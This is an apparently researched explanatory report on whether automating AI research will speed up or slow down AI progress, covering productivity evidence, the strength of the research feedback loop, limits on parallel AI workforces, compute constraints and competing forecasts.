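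His result is compatible with scale dependence. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still make discoveries that take little compute to find, like the transformer, but some of them would save much less compute than they would in a larger run.

### AI as a researcher

AI could supply research effort that companies can't hire. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about 4× with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

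Self-reports and lines of code are weak evidence of better research. Comparing models' research decisions with those of human researchers is more direct. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Other tests show clear limits. METR had an AI agent work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but found almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, but their progress didn't level off so soon. The agent's results come from a single run. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

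Anthropic's 2026 index of AI's role in its research gives a similar impression, because the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's internal models is too uncertain to contradict that finding.

### How strong the feedback is

Better AI can do more research, which leads to better AI. This loop keeps speeding up only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

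In the simplest case, AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency (*r* = 1.25). Doubling the effort then makes software 2.4 times as efficient, which raises effort 2.4-fold and leads to a further gain of about 3×. Each gain is larger than the last. If *r* is 0.8, the successive gains are 1.7×, 1.6× and 1.4×, and the process fades out.

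The outcome therefore depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides. *GATE* cites values of around 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve 3× a year and that research effort grows at the same rate, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. If algorithms improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses in his Epoch AI article, the same growth in effort gives an *r* of 2.1.

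Ho nevertheless thinks such estimates may be far too high, because they attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. More researchers alone could not have produced those gains. He leans against expecting runaway progress, though he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more favourable, concluding that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson estimates a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten.

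AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the current loop:

loop strength = *r* × growth in research effort per index point × index points per unit of ln(effective compute)

If this figure is above 1, progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips. With *r* at 1 and the last term at 6.5, one extra index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to reach that threshold. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's best model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful, and a fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is only 9% per point.

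That conclusion depends heavily on *r*, as the following loop strengths show.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination in the table exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4× figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. But the table uses averages since early 2025, and the effect of each further point is probably rising. The step up to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step up to GPT-2 did.

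If the feedback loop has a strength below 1, AI could still speed up progress considerably without starting a runaway process. At a strength of 0.5, for example, a 1% gain from some other source leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%.

### Limits on a large AI workforce

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that adding researchers eventually stops helping, contrary to what the equations assume. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

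AI research is also slowed by work that must be done in sequence. If each experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the one before, a company can complete only four a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. The larger group can run other experiments in parallel, but only if it can think of useful ones that differ from one another. If the researchers are copies of the same AI model, they tend to share the same biases and are likely to duplicate work, but they can share code and results instantly and need no training when they join.

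Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If methods for dividing up work improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual calculations hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, progress still speeds up, but less sharply. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate only once. Nobody has measured which applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how far they get in a fixed time.

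Progress can also stall if AI is good at only some of the work. Suppose two necessary parts of training each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 10 times as efficient speeds up training by 1.8×, and making it 100 times as efficient speeds it up by 1.98×. The overall speed-up stays below 2× until somebody improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary spurts are very likely.

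They also expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could improve very quickly at these tasks, including parts of AI research, but much more slowly at work with no clear right answer.

Experiments are another constraint, since they need compute as well as ideas. By one estimate, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If more AI labour can't replace that compute, a larger AI workforce would do little to speed up research without more chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

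### Three expectations

The AI Futures Project and Dario Amodei expect acceleration. Progress on several measures of ability already sped up in 2024, and spending on compute is still rising quickly. In under two years, AI has gone from being of doubtful help to AI researchers to being a large part of their daily work. Much of that work produces results a computer can check, which is the kind of work AI does best. By the calculation above, the loop doesn't need to exceed 1 to make the next few years faster than the last few. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

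The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow, and much of the support for his view comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Spending can't grow 4× a year for another five years, and the staff of AI companies can't keep tripling. If a large part of algorithmic progress came from using old discoveries in larger runs, that progress will slow when growth in compute does. Algorithmic progress would also slow within a year or two if research effort stopped growing, because that effort had been growing so fast. The argument assumes only that exponential growth in budgets will end, which it eventually must. It is weakest on timing, since people who expected an early slowdown have been wrong before.

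The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for outcomes ranging from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration. Uncertainty about *r* and about AI's real contribution to research is enough to justify this range. AI may also take over more of the research in the same few years that budgets reach their limits. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on quantities that AI companies could measure but mostly don't publish, such as how much of their research spending goes on running AI models.

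In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. These are low probabilities for a very large change, and they predate most of the evidence from 2026. Acceleration and slowing both seem plausible enough to include in a forecast.

### Decisions

Safety concerns and local opposition can slow AI development even when developers have the money, chips and ideas to continue. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models over safety concerns, although no shortage of chips or money forced it to stop. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects over three years were worth $85 billion.

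A pause can delay a trend without changing its rate. If developers stop for three months and then carry on as before, every later result arrives about three months late. A permanent limit on the size of training runs would instead change the rate. Past data on chips and algorithms can't show whether governments and companies will choose a pause or a permanent limit.
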